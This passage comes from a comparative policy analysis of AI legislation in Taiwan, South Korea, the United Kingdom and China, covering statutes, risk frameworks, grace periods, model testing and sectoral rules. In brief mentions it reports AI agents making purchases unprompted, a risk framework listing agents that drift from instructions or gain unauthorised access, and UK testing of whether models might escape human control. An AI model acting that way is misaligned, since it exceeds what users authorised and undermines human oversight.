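The definition of AI hardly changed between the draft and the act. Tseng and Huang, in *NSTC announced the draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, quote the draft as covering machine-based systems that can operate autonomously, and autonomy is still the first element of the act's definition. The act doesn't mention generative AI, chatbots, general-purpose models or agents, although all of these developed a great deal while the bill was pending. It also covers nearly the same subjects that the NSTC listed in July 2023. The text shows no sign that the drafters learned anything about the technology during the delay.

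The changes were mostly administrative. Ten months after the cabinet took the bill away from the NSTC, the legislature made it the lead authority. The NSTC now runs the committee's office, while MODA classifies risks. The rules on agencies' own use of AI are a real improvement, and they resemble the 2023 guidelines for civil servants, which already called for risk assessments. This may be the only place where starting with guidelines shaped the law.

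Other changes look like the result of bargaining. One group of legislators proposed making intellectual property protection a separate principle, but the final list leaves it out. Article 11, which came from legislators' bills, requires the government to provide "fair use" for AI development and training. 章 objects that the government can't do this, because in Taiwan only the copyright statute and the courts decide what counts as fair use. More than six years after the first bill, the act still contains this basic drafting mistake.

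The delay probably set back rules for AI in areas such as hiring and medicine by most of two years. The act puts hardly any duties on companies, so passing it earlier would have protected few people directly, but it also set a two-year deadline for the ministries. If the government had delivered its bill in September 2023 and the legislature had again taken four months, that deadline would have fallen around January 2026. Some of the delay might have happened anyway, since MODA also needed to work out a risk framework. Still, the government could more or less have published the same text in 2023.

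### Critics of a short law

The human rights association's phrase "castle in the air" fairly sums up critics' objections to the 2024 draft, which named seven principles but provided no procedure for applying them and no remedy for people harmed by AI systems. The Judicial Reform Foundation, another civil society group, argued in its comments on the draft that people's rights are secure only when the law recognises them in a workable and accountable system. The Taipei Times argued in its editorial that so much flexibility would help the technology develop but do little to protect people. *歐盟《人工智慧法》之制度設計、規範內涵與治理侷限*, an article in a law journal of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, criticised the country's lack of an overall regulatory strategy and of laws for individual sectors, and argued that data protection law could not take the place of AI law.

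The final text partly addresses this. Ministries now have to write rules by a deadline, and agencies have to assess the AI they use. But 章, writing after the act passed, still thought it would have little effect. In 章's view, the act does not define people's rights when a company or an agency uses AI on them, so they have nothing to invoke in court, and this is a worse defect than the lack of fines.

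The association also feared that the clause favouring new technology would override the Personal Data Protection Act and the rules on medical devices and finance, removing existing protections. The basic act keeps a similar clause, but the danger looks smaller than the association thought. As 章 points out, Taiwanese law gives a specific statute priority over a general one, and a basic act is very general. A ministry could still rely on the clause when a specific law is ambiguous.

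Those who favour a short act can reply with the usual argument that principles last and ministries can rewrite the detail. K&L Gates says the act focuses on core principles, with detailed regulation to follow. Events in 2026 partly support this argument. MODA published its risk framework less than six months after the act took effect, and the framework covers AI agents, which the act never names, without legislators having to amend anything. In the EU, by contrast, drafters had to add a new chapter for general-purpose models while the bill was in progress.

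The argument proves less than it seems to, though, because a statute that requires little of companies has few requirements that can become outdated. The harder test will be whether the ministries' rules, which aren't due for another year, are both specific enough to protect someone and easy enough to change. The act's brevity also doesn't justify the delay, since four pages of principles that will still be sound in 2035 would have been sound in 2023.

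### Sorting the risks

In March 2026 MODA sent the cabinet its draft AI risk classification framework. Taiwan's Central News Agency reported that MODA published version 1.0 on 7 July and that it took effect immediately. MODA's *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026) lists 20 types of risk in three groups: flaws in the technology, such as bias or security holes; problems in how people use it, such as over-reliance or deepfake fraud; and effects on society and the environment.

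A ministry first lists the AI applications in its field and checks each one against the 20 types of risk. For every risk that applies, it asks whether the application could cause serious harm to national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. At this stage officials must ignore existing laws and safeguards. If serious harm is possible, the application is high-risk. The ministry then looks at which rules already exist and fills the gaps with measures ranging from industry codes to prior approval or a ban.

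The framework gives systematic unequal treatment in recruitment as an example of serious harm to basic rights. If the labour ministry examined a program that ranks job applicants, it would therefore probably have to treat the program as high-risk, even if anti-discrimination law already covers the harm. The vendor would have to attach a warning, and the government would have to settle who pays when the program discriminates. The ministry would decide whether the vendor must also test the program for bias before selling it.

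This differs a good deal from a statutory list of high-risk uses, because two ministries could reach different conclusions about similar software, and a company can't tell from the framework alone how its software will be classified. Tseng and Cheng note in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework* that the framework does not directly bind AI outside government. MODA also tells ministries to weigh what society loses by not adopting AI, which an official under pressure from industry could easily use as an excuse not to act. But MODA has promised to review the list regularly, and a ministry that can't yet judge an application must monitor it and reassess it in the next round.

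Premier Cho Jung-tai had set the timetable in May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026). Agencies were to assess their own use of AI by July and set up internal controls within a year, and ministries were to finish their rules and industry guidelines by January 2028. Along with the act, the legislature had passed a resolution requiring studies of AI's impact on children, human rights and gender. The Central News Agency reported in July 2026 that experts had ranked deepfakes among the top three risks in all three studies and advised the government to give them priority. The Taipei Times editorial had complained about faked voices and deepfake scams two years earlier. At the end of 2026, ministries have a common method, a ranking of the worst risks, and about thirteen months to turn them into rules.

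### Waiting to see about AI agents

The government still makes the same argument about newer technology. On 18 March 2026, two opposition legislators asked Lin Yi-jing, the digital minister, how the government would regulate AI agents. They were worried about OpenClaw, an open-source agent with flaws that could let attackers take over users' machines and steal passwords. Lin replied that the ministry would follow how agents developed and then propose guidelines (Taipei Times, 2026). TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan To Take Wait-and-see Approach On AI Agent Regulation* attributes this approach to the technology evolving faster than the law.

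Lin was talking about two decisions, and waiting makes much more sense for one than for the other. The first is whether the government should use agents in its own systems. Lin expected this to happen eventually, because agents would make civil servants more efficient, but thought that nobody had yet found all the security risks. By waiting, the government gives up some efficiency but avoids mistakes in systems that hold health and tax records, and it can still start later. This resembles the forest owner's choice in the economics of waiting.

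The other decision is whether to set rules for agents that the public already uses, and the ministry's waiting does not slow that use. Lin told legislators that some people's agents had made purchases by themselves, and others on the finance committee worried about agents entering the wrong number of shares in a stock order. Peng Jin-lung, the head of the financial regulator, said existing guidelines covered AI in finance but agents needed more study. He gave no date.

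MODA's own framework, published less than four months later, is firmer on this point. One of the 20 risks it lists is an agent that drifts from its instructions or gains unauthorised access, and its examples of serious harm include unauthorised financial transactions and entry into government systems. When an application's danger is uncertain, the framework tells ministries to collect data on its use and comments from those affected while they wait, so that they notice a growing risk early and start work before harm is confirmed.

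## South Korea passes its act, amends it and holds back enforcement

South Korea's basic act took effect on 22 January 2026, eight days after Taiwan's. Taiwan's act mostly gives tasks to the government, while South Korea's also requires companies to label AI-generated material, control the risks of sensitive uses and monitor very large models. But the government had already decided that for at least a year it would generally not investigate or fine anyone. Parliament amended the act 23 days before it took effect, and members have proposed many more changes since.

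### Seven bills, then nineteen

South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, sits for four-year terms, and any bill it has not passed by the end of a term lapses. Members introduced the first general AI bills in 2020, early in the 21st Assembly. In February 2023 a subcommittee merged seven bills into one draft based on the principle "allow first, regulate later". The draft would have let companies develop and release new AI freely, and the state could have restricted it only where it endangered people's lives, safety or rights, or seriously harmed the public interest.

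Human rights groups objected that the merged draft would protect people only after something had gone wrong. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability* describes another proposal from the same Assembly, which would have given users of high-risk AI a right to demand explanations and raise objections, and created a committee to mediate disputes. The merged draft never reached a full vote and lapsed in May 2024.

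The next Assembly passed the act within seven months, on 26 December 2024. The law professor Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, counts 19 bills in the text. Both main parties supported it, although President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law that month and the Assembly had impeached him. In Canada, a prime minister's resignation ended the country's AI bill eleven days later.

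| Subject | Merged draft, February 2023 | Act, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General principle | Allow first, regulate later | No such principle |
| Sensitive uses | "High-risk" fields, with notice to users and safeguards | "High-impact" fields, with notice to users and safeguards |
| Generative AI | No specific duties | Notice to users and labels on output |
| Very large models | No specific duties | Safety duties above a compute threshold |

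Generative AI accounts for most of the difference. The subcommittee approved its draft less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, too soon to learn much from it. According to a government notice on smartcity.go.kr (2024), the act singles out high-impact and generative AI to prevent problems caused by technical limits and misuse. Legislators could have seen some of those problems earlier. *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, describes iLuda, a Korean chatbot whose developer suspended it in January 2021, soon after launch, because it used abusive language.

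The lapse of the 2023 draft improved the law but was probably not necessary. The new Assembly wrote the missing parts in seven months, so it could have added them to an act passed in 2023, although companies would have fought to keep "allow first, regulate later" once it was law.

Meanwhile the Assembly passed laws against some narrower harms. Lee lists two from 2024, a ban on election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote and a law that made viewing sexual deepfakes a crime. The Personal Information Protection Act, which has its own enforcement agency, also applied throughout.

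### What companies have to do

The act covers companies that develop AI and companies that build it into their products. Their main duties depend on the kind of AI.

- **Generative AI.** Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses it, and must label the output. Where images, sound or video could pass for real, the notice has to be clear.
- **High-impact AI.** Companies must again tell users in advance. They must also manage risks, explain the system's results and the criteria behind them, protect users, arrange for human oversight and keep records.
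- **High-performance AI.** This is the act's category for very large models. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science minister.

*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the ten high-impact fields: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, decisions about individuals such as hiring and lending, transport, government decisions that affect the public, and the assessment of schoolchildren. A system in one of these fields counts as high-impact only if it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The company must judge this itself before release, and can ask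 the ministry to check. According to the law firm Cooley, the company need only "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights.

South Korea's threshold for a high-performance model is 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the EU's. The 10,000 chips that would pass the EU's threshold in twelve days would take almost four months to pass South Korea's. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, also lists state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights among the criteria.

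Only six of the act's 43 articles, Articles 31 to 36, impose these duties and require some foreign companies to appoint a local representative, according to the official list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2025). Much of the rest tells the government how to support the industry, including with training data, help for start-ups, AI clusters and data centres. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, calls the act the first statute to combine a national strategy, an industrial policy and regulation, but argues that its blunt mandates weaken the promotional side.

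### The decree and the missing notices

The act left most of the working detail to the executive. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, finds that it gives little detail on how far the duties reach or which company in the supply chain carries each one. A presidential decree filled in some of the detail by setting the compute threshold, the criteria for judging whether a system is high-impact, and the size at which a foreign company needs a representative. The act also allowed the decree to add high-impact fields, but the ministry chose not to add any.

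The science ministry had a year to write the decree and used nearly all of it. It promised a draft by the end of June 2025 but, according to Lee, published one with 34 provisions on 8 September. Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment* reported that formal consultation ran from 12 November to 22 December, so companies could not have known the final text more than a month before they had to follow it.

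Ministerial notices, which rank below the decree, set out how to carry out particular duties. The ministry opened consultation on a notice for high-impact AI in March 2026 and on one for large models in July. It had issued neither by the end of October, according to *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) in the Busan newspaper Busan Ilbo. The two most demanding sets of duties therefore still lacked detailed rules nine months after the act took effect.

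Secondary rules make a law easier to correct only if the ministry writes them. The Assembly set a compliance date for companies but let the ministry finish the rules afterwards. Guidelines filled part of the gap, and the International Trade Administration lists five sets of them, including one on deciding whether a system is high-impact. But they are not binding, so a company that follows them cannot be sure it has complied with the law.

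Some Korean lawyers now want less flexibility. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the technology daily Electronic Times that the act or a binding decree should define "significant impact", because companies need to predict whether the law applies to them (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). This seems right for rules on who is covered, but the ministry could still leave testing methods, which change faster, to notices.

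### An amendment before the first day

On 30 December 2025 the Assembly passed its first amendment, which merged nine bills. According to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025), the aim was largely to give a legal basis to things the government had announced since the act passed. The amendment

- renamed the presidential committee on AI,
- provided for a national AI research institute,
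- gave the public sector a role in promoting AI innovation, and
- supported access to AI for vulnerable groups, including people with disabilities.

Most of this took effect with the act. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported that the provisions for public bodies to consider AI products first, and those on vulnerable groups, followed on 21 July 2026.

These changes concerned how the government organises itself and whom it supports. They were not a response to any new development in AI and did not alter companies' duties. They are evidence that South Korea can amend the act quickly when few people object.

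### A year without investigations

In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period of at least one year for fines, during which it would help companies comply. It also suspended investigations, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. Companies had wanted more time, and at least one legislator had proposed postponing the whole act until January 2029. Lee reports that the government chose the grace period in response, partly because the EU's timetable was slipping. Legislators who look to other countries for experience can also copy their delays.

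The ministry defended a light touch from the start, calling its approach "minimum regulation". Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act to Take Effect in 2 Days* summed up the ministry's answer to industry as promotion over regulation. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, put the argument most clearly in September 2026, in a post quoted in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026). Bae wrote that moderating the pace is quite different for a country in the lead than for one that has to catch up and create new markets at the same time, and that South Korea should press the accelerator on research and use but have brakes that work.

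The fines were small to begin with. The maximum is 30 million won, about $20,000, while the EU's highest fine is about 2,000 times as large. Cooley's list of offences that can lead to one is also short:

- failing to tell users about the use of AI,
- failing to appoint a local representative, and
- defying a corrective order or refusing an inspection.

A company that never writes a risk management plan thus faces no fine until the ministry orders it to write one and it refuses. This makes the pause in investigations more important than the pause in fines. Investigators could otherwise find out which companies comply and order the others to improve, which would probably matter more to a large company than a $20,000 fine.

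Bae's promise of working brakes also depends on funding. The ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, a 224-fold gap, according to *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026). Data centres cost far more than safety researchers, so the ratio overstates the neglect, but 30 billion won is still a small budget for a country that wants to be among the top three in AI.

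### Too vague and too weak

Start-ups complained that vague duties would hurt them even without fines. Lim Jung-wook, co-head of the support group Startup Alliance, told reporters on the day the act took effect that founders resented having to go first while key details were unsettled. The group feared that companies would choose safe, less innovative products to avoid legal risk, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). President Lee Jae-myung was sympathetic and told officials to listen to industry.

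The usual evidence that companies were unprepared is a Startup Alliance survey from December 2025, in which only 2% of 101 AI start-ups had a plan and were preparing to comply. But the Startup Alliance wanted relief, and it ran the survey before the act took effect, when the decree was still out for consultation. Many small companies would have had no plan at that stage. The survey does not show how many were ready after a year of guidance.

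The questions companies have asked since are better evidence. By late September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system counted as high-impact. The guidelines let a company mark AI output with a watermark that only machines can read, but it must then also tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output. Companies have repeatedly complained that this leaves them little reason to use invisible watermarks.

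Large companies found other gaps. In October the Federation of Korean Industries, whose members include the biggest conglomerates, asked for 19 changes. The act defines generative AI as AI that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data, and the federation fears this could cover software that only calculates a score or a probability. It also asked whether the duties apply to a tool a company builds for its own staff or shares with an affiliate. In both cases the legal definition fits ordinary products poorly, and lawmakers could have written a better one in 2024.

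Other critics say that the government stripped the law of its force before it took effect. The privacy lawyer Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, wrote after the first draft of the decree that the ministry had postponed the consequences and then narrowed the scope. The ministry wrote in its own documents that it aimed for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min expected very few models ever to reach the compute threshold, and concluded that only data protection law could still restrain companies. The forecast about the threshold is doubtful because the threshold is fixed and developers keep training larger models, but the rest of the criticism holds up well. The old principle of "allow first, regulate later" had lapsed with the 2023 draft, and the grace period brought much of it back without a vote.

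Human rights lawyers add that the act does little for individuals. Lee notes that it would require only a label on sexually explicit images like those people made with Grok in January 2026. Victims have some protection under an older statute, South Korea's sexual violence law, which punishes people who make such images in order to distribute them.

The two complaints are compatible, because a careful start-up has to pay a lawyer to learn whether it has a duty at all, while a large company that ignores a clear duty risks little. Even specialists have read the text differently. Min read the draft decree as exempting a business that uses AI from separate measures once the developer had complied. A year later the Federation of Korean Industries was still asking the government to divide the duties between developers and businesses that use AI, because the law put notice, labelling and risk management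 on both. This uncertainty is generally harder on small firms than on firms with lawyers.

### More bills, in both directions

Members proposed nine further amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026 alone. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, described the main ones:

| Proposed change | Effect on companies or agencies |
|---|---|
| The state designates and manages models that threaten national security or public safety | Stricter |
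| Companies limit in advance what an AI agent may do, and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems | Stricter |
| Public bodies review security before using AI and control its access | Stricter |
| AI that decides job placement, tasks or personnel matters counts as high-impact | Stricter |
| Companies may train AI on data that is not personal | Looser |
| Simple editing, such as colour correction, needs no AI label | Looser |
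| Developers add machine-readable marks, and service providers add visible ones | Clearer division of duties |

The proposals on agents and dangerous models respond to changes in the technology. The proposals on labels respond to problems with the act itself, and the proposal to divide labelling duties would settle much of the argument about invisible watermarks. Legislators could not have discovered these problems by waiting, because companies began asking the ministry detailed questions only once they had to label their output.

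By early August, seven of the nine bills were with the science committee and the other two were open for public comment. In late September the committee was still examining how to divide labelling duties. Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported in October that another amendment on data had passed, requiring training data built through government projects to go to AI Hub, a public platform.

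The number of proposals is becoming a problem. Members of the present Assembly introduced 477 bills that mention AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the four years of the previous Assembly. In November the National AI Strategy Committee, the renamed presidential body, adopted a framework to keep AI bills consistent. The framework calls for considering amendments to the basic act or another existing law before writing a new one, according to *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026). A framework statute like the basic act is somewhat useful here even when its duties are weak, because it gives legislators one place to put a new rule on agents.

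### Was it cheaper than waiting?

Passing a law early is better than waiting if legislators can easily correct it. South Korea amended its act within a year, but the amendments that passed added support for industry or reorganised the government. Proposals to change what companies must do were still in committee in the autumn. It is therefore unknown how hard it would be to correct a contested duty, but the EU's experience suggests it would be harder than passing the earlier amendments.

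Uncertainty about the rules has already burdened companies. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, quoted an AI developer who described the risk of building a system to provisional standards and having to rebuild it when they change. The burden is heavier for small companies. But most of it comes from the ministry's late notices, not from the decision to legislate in 2024. If the Assembly had waited until 2026 to pass the same act, the ministry would presumably have started writing the notices later too, and companies would have faced the same uncertainty two years later.

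Passing the act early has probably done less harm than waiting would have, mainly because the act requires so little. The benefit has also been small. Users should now see more labels, and legislators know which definitions cause trouble. But because investigations are suspended, nobody knows how many companies label their output, or whether hospitals and lenders have put the safeguards for high-impact AI in place. The government has lost most of the evidence that a year of the law could have provided, in exchange for sparing companies a fine of $20,000.

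The same trade-off applies to an extension. The ministry said in January 2026 that it might lengthen the grace period if industry conditions required it. In December the Korea Enterprises Federation asked it to do so, citing unclear transparency standards and the unfinished notice on high-impact AI, according to *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”* (김, 2026). The government had not announced a decision, and the first year of the grace period was due to end in January 2027.

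Lee argues against extending the whole period and proposes phased enforcement with higher penalties. Because some of the rules are unfinished, there is a case for phasing. The ministry could start investigating whether companies tell users that a service uses AI, a duty they can meet with one sentence on a screen. It could delay enforcing the high-impact and large-model duties until a fixed time after it issues the notices for them. A general extension would excuse companies that have done nothing to meet the simple disclosure duty, and it would remove the ministry's own deadline for finishing the remaining rules.

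## The United Kingdom and China go without a general law and fill the gap differently

Unlike South Korea, which has an AI act whose enforcement its government can delay, the United Kingdom and China have no general AI law. China's government put one on its agenda in 2023 and Britain's did so in 2024, but both later dropped it. Since then, British ministers have relied mostly on existing regulators and on AI companies voluntarily letting the state test their models. Chinese regulators have issued a series of binding rules, each covering one kind of AI.

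### Why Britain said it would wait

The Conservative government set out its policy in a March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers argued that rigid new legal requirements could hold back innovation and make it harder to respond to later advances, so they asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields. *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists them as safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. The principles had no legal force, but ministers expected to place a duty on regulators to take account of them after a trial period. This plan resembles the "guidelines first" policy that Taiwan adopted the same year.

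The government's formal response to its consultation, in February 2024, was more exact about what it was waiting for. Ministers accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, once people understood the risks better. For the most capable general-purpose models, they would consider binding rules if

- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks,
- they doubted that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary commitments, and
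- they were confident that the rules would work without unduly harming innovation and competition.

Few governments that postpone an AI law publish conditions that others can check. The UK government did, but a parliamentary committee wanted them to be more precise. According to Tech Monitor, the committee asked for the criteria that would trigger a decision to legislate, including "model performance indicators" and computing power. Its report came out on 28 May 2024, six days after the prime minister called an election, so the request passed to the next government.

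The second condition already looked close to being met. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release, and the United Kingdom set up an AI Safety Institute to run the tests. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee found the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models. Under the government's criteria, a refusal to give access was a reason to legislate, and the MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

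### The bill that nobody has seen

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, it said more cautiously that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The government then delayed the bill several times.

- In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would come within the next year. It would make the testing agreements legally binding and the institute independent of ministers.
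- In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it because they wanted to stay in step with the new Trump administration.
- In June 2025 the same newspaper reported that they now wanted a wider bill, which would also deal with copyright and take at least another year.
- The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill.

The government never published a draft, so there is no first text to set against a later one.

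By 2026 ministers were also giving different reasons. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June (Hansard, 2026), the Conservative Lord Harper asked why the government had dropped its promise. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered that AI has many applications, that existing regulators know their own sectors, and that most AI should therefore be regulated at the point of use. That may be a good argument about hiring software, but it does not explain the change, because the promised bill concerned developers and AI had just as many applications in 2024. Her argument is also about how to design the law, and would hold whether or not anyone learned more about the risks.

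Andy Burnham became prime minister that summer, and for a while the government seemed to be moving back towards legislation. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying in September that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

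On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out a law to slow or regulate the most advanced AI. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. His main reason, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, was that Britain might lose access to the newest models. Reynolds also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. That same week the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm.

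Between 2023 and 2026, the British government's official objection to a general AI law changed from not knowing enough about the risks to not wanting to provoke the companies. The first objection had become much weaker by July 2026, when Narayan told MPs that the risks of advanced AI were the most important set of risks facing the country. The government learned a good deal while it waited but based its decision on how the companies might react, so it made little use of the option value of waiting.

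### What the AI Security Institute can do

The institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is the most original part of the British approach. It has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. They test whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it might escape human control. By June 2026 they had tested more than 30 models, and Lloyd told the Lords that OpenAI and Anthropic had strengthened their safeguards as a result. The institute also passes its findings to the security services. When Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a small group of partners, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer.

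None of this rests on a legal power. In July the Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard pressed Narayan on the point, in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The exchange makes it fairly clear what the institute cannot compel a company to do:

- **Hand over a model before release.** Companies choose whether to take part.
- **Allow enough time.** Maynard said that the institute had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the testing window was so short.
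- **Supply the version that the public will use.** For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the institute had not been able to check that the safeguards worked in the final configuration.
- **Delay or change a release.** "We cannot stop those models," Narayan said, adding that nobody could stop capable Chinese models either.

Narayan disputed Maynard's conclusion, said the institute had carried out a fairly full set of evaluations, and offered to send the committee the details. But he also called Britain's access "very tenuous". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models. In October Narayan reported that the government had spent weeks working with the companies and Washington to keep that access, and that the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The arrangement therefore depends on the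 US government as well as on the companies.

Narayan defended Britain's approach by its results. As far as the minister knew, no country outside the United States had used a statute to obtain models before release, and only Britain had obtained them from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI by any means. This is a serious argument, since even the EU, which has a statute, learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

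The argument against a law would be stronger if ministers had to choose between a law and access to the models. Kyle's plan in 2024 was to write the existing agreements into a statute, and nobody has found out whether the companies would have accepted that. They sell their models in the EU, where the law requires providers to evaluate the most advanced ones. But the EU is a much larger market, and a company could stay in Britain and still stop giving the institute early access. Constantin notes that the Guardian reported officials feared this.

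The objection does not apply to Tarassenko's smaller proposal to make the institute an independent statutory body. The institute is currently a unit inside a government department, and a future government could close it overnight. Tarassenko's bill would have secured its functions of testing models and advising Parliament. Making the institute independent would require nothing of the companies, so they would seem to have no reason to withdraw over it.

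### Regulators and narrow laws

Outside the institute's field, British companies follow the same law as before, and regulators decide how it applies to AI. In January 2026 the government wrote to 19 regulators asking for their plans to enable safe innovation. It also announced a bill that would let companies test new products under relaxed rules. Lord Holmes, a Conservative who has campaigned for a general AI act, asked what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. Baroness Harding, another Conservative, wanted a commission like the Warnock committee on embryo research. That precedent is quite apt because, after the committee reported in 1984, a voluntary licensing body supervised clinics before Parliament passed a statute in 1990.

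Parliament has passed several narrow laws that affect AI. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes platforms deal with illegal content, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a system for authorising self-driving cars, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create fake intimate images of an adult without consent. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and water, may go further. It was in the House of Lords in October when ministers decided to use it for AI risks as well. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October and says it aims to understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent them from happening again. Consultation and secondary rules are to follow.

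Smith (2026), in the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that is right, ministers asked Parliament for a power to test in October, and in December the business secretary did not want to turn it into a general duty. Parliament would also be approving the power before seeing the rules made under it, which was the main complaint about Canada's bill.

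### China's general law enters and leaves the plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes a legislative plan each year. In June 2023 it announced that it was preparing to submit a draft AI law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese statutes. The 2024 plan repeated the item. The 2025 plan, published that May, left out the draft law and referred more loosely to legislative work to promote the healthy development of AI.

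A list of this kind does not include reasons for removing an item. The phrase "healthy development" fits the attitude of Chinese regulators, who have described their approach since 2023 as "inclusive and prudent", with different levels of supervision for different kinds of service. Legislators had drafts to work from. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023, with a national AI office and a list of activities that would need a permit, and another group of scholars published its own draft in March 2024.

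By June 2026 China had returned to AI legislation, committing to more research and to moving ahead with drafting, according to *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay by Sun Xiaoxia, a law professor at Zhejiang University. Three years earlier the State Council had been preparing to submit a finished draft, so the project seems to have gone back to an earlier stage.

Sun does not object to a general law, but argues against building one around a list of risks. Sun thinks the public treats bias, unemployment, loss of privacy and runaway superintelligence as if they would all happen together, although that is less likely than any one of them happening. A regulator who shares this "risk anxiety" will restrict too much. Sun would look at three things: what a system can do (*neng*), how well it understands and judges (*zhi*), and what task people give it (*shi*). Danger comes from a mismatch between these,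 as when a fluent system with poor judgement helps to decide court cases. Sun therefore argues that the law should treat fields differently and adjust as AI matures.

| Field | Sun's priority |
|---|---|
| Courts and education | Human judgement before efficiency |
| Medicine, driving and the military | Capability and judgement must both meet safety standards |
| Finance and public administration | Fairness, audits and due process before efficiency |
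| Media and industry | Efficiency first, within limits set by copyright, truthfulness and labour protection |

The point about joint probability is correct but is a weak objection to a list of risks. A duty to test hiring software for bias makes sense if bias alone is likely, whatever happens with superintelligence. Sun's alternative also requires more knowledge than a list does. Matching rules to AI's maturity requires deciding how mature it is, and Sun admits that the standard for genuine understanding is vague. A law built on that judgement would be hard to write while the technology is changing, and its stages would need constant revision.

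### Four sets of binding rules

China has no general AI law, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has written binding rules with other ministries. The rules are based largely on statutes about cybersecurity, data and personal information. They are quick to issue because the legislature does not vote on them.

| Rule | Technology it answered | Draft | In force | Time from technology to rule |
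|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Personalised feeds, such as the news app Toutiao, launched in 2012 | August 2021 | 1 March 2022 | About nine and a half years |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | Deepfakes, which spread online from late 2017 | January 2022 | 10 January 2023 | About five years |
| Generative AI services | ChatGPT, released in November 2022 | April 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Eight and a half months |
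| Labelling of AI-generated content | The same generative tools | September 2024 | 1 September 2025 | Two years and nine months |

The regulators clearly became faster, though the last column makes them look slightly too fast on chatbots and slightly too slow on deepfakes. A rule on online audio and video had already required labels on deepfakes from January 2020. The deep synthesis rules, which officials signed five days before ChatGPT came out, also covered programs that write text and hold conversations, so the regulators could build on them when they wrote the generative AI rules.

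The first set lets people switch off personalised recommendations and forbids companies to use algorithms for unfair price discrimination. It also requires companies whose services can shape public opinion to register their algorithms with the state. Under the second, a company whose tools can edit a real person's face or voice must prompt its users to notify that person and get their separate consent, and the company must label realistic output. The 2025 rules extend the labelling requirement. Services must put a visible or audible mark on AI-generated material in many cases and a hidden one in the file's data, and platforms must check uploads for the marks.

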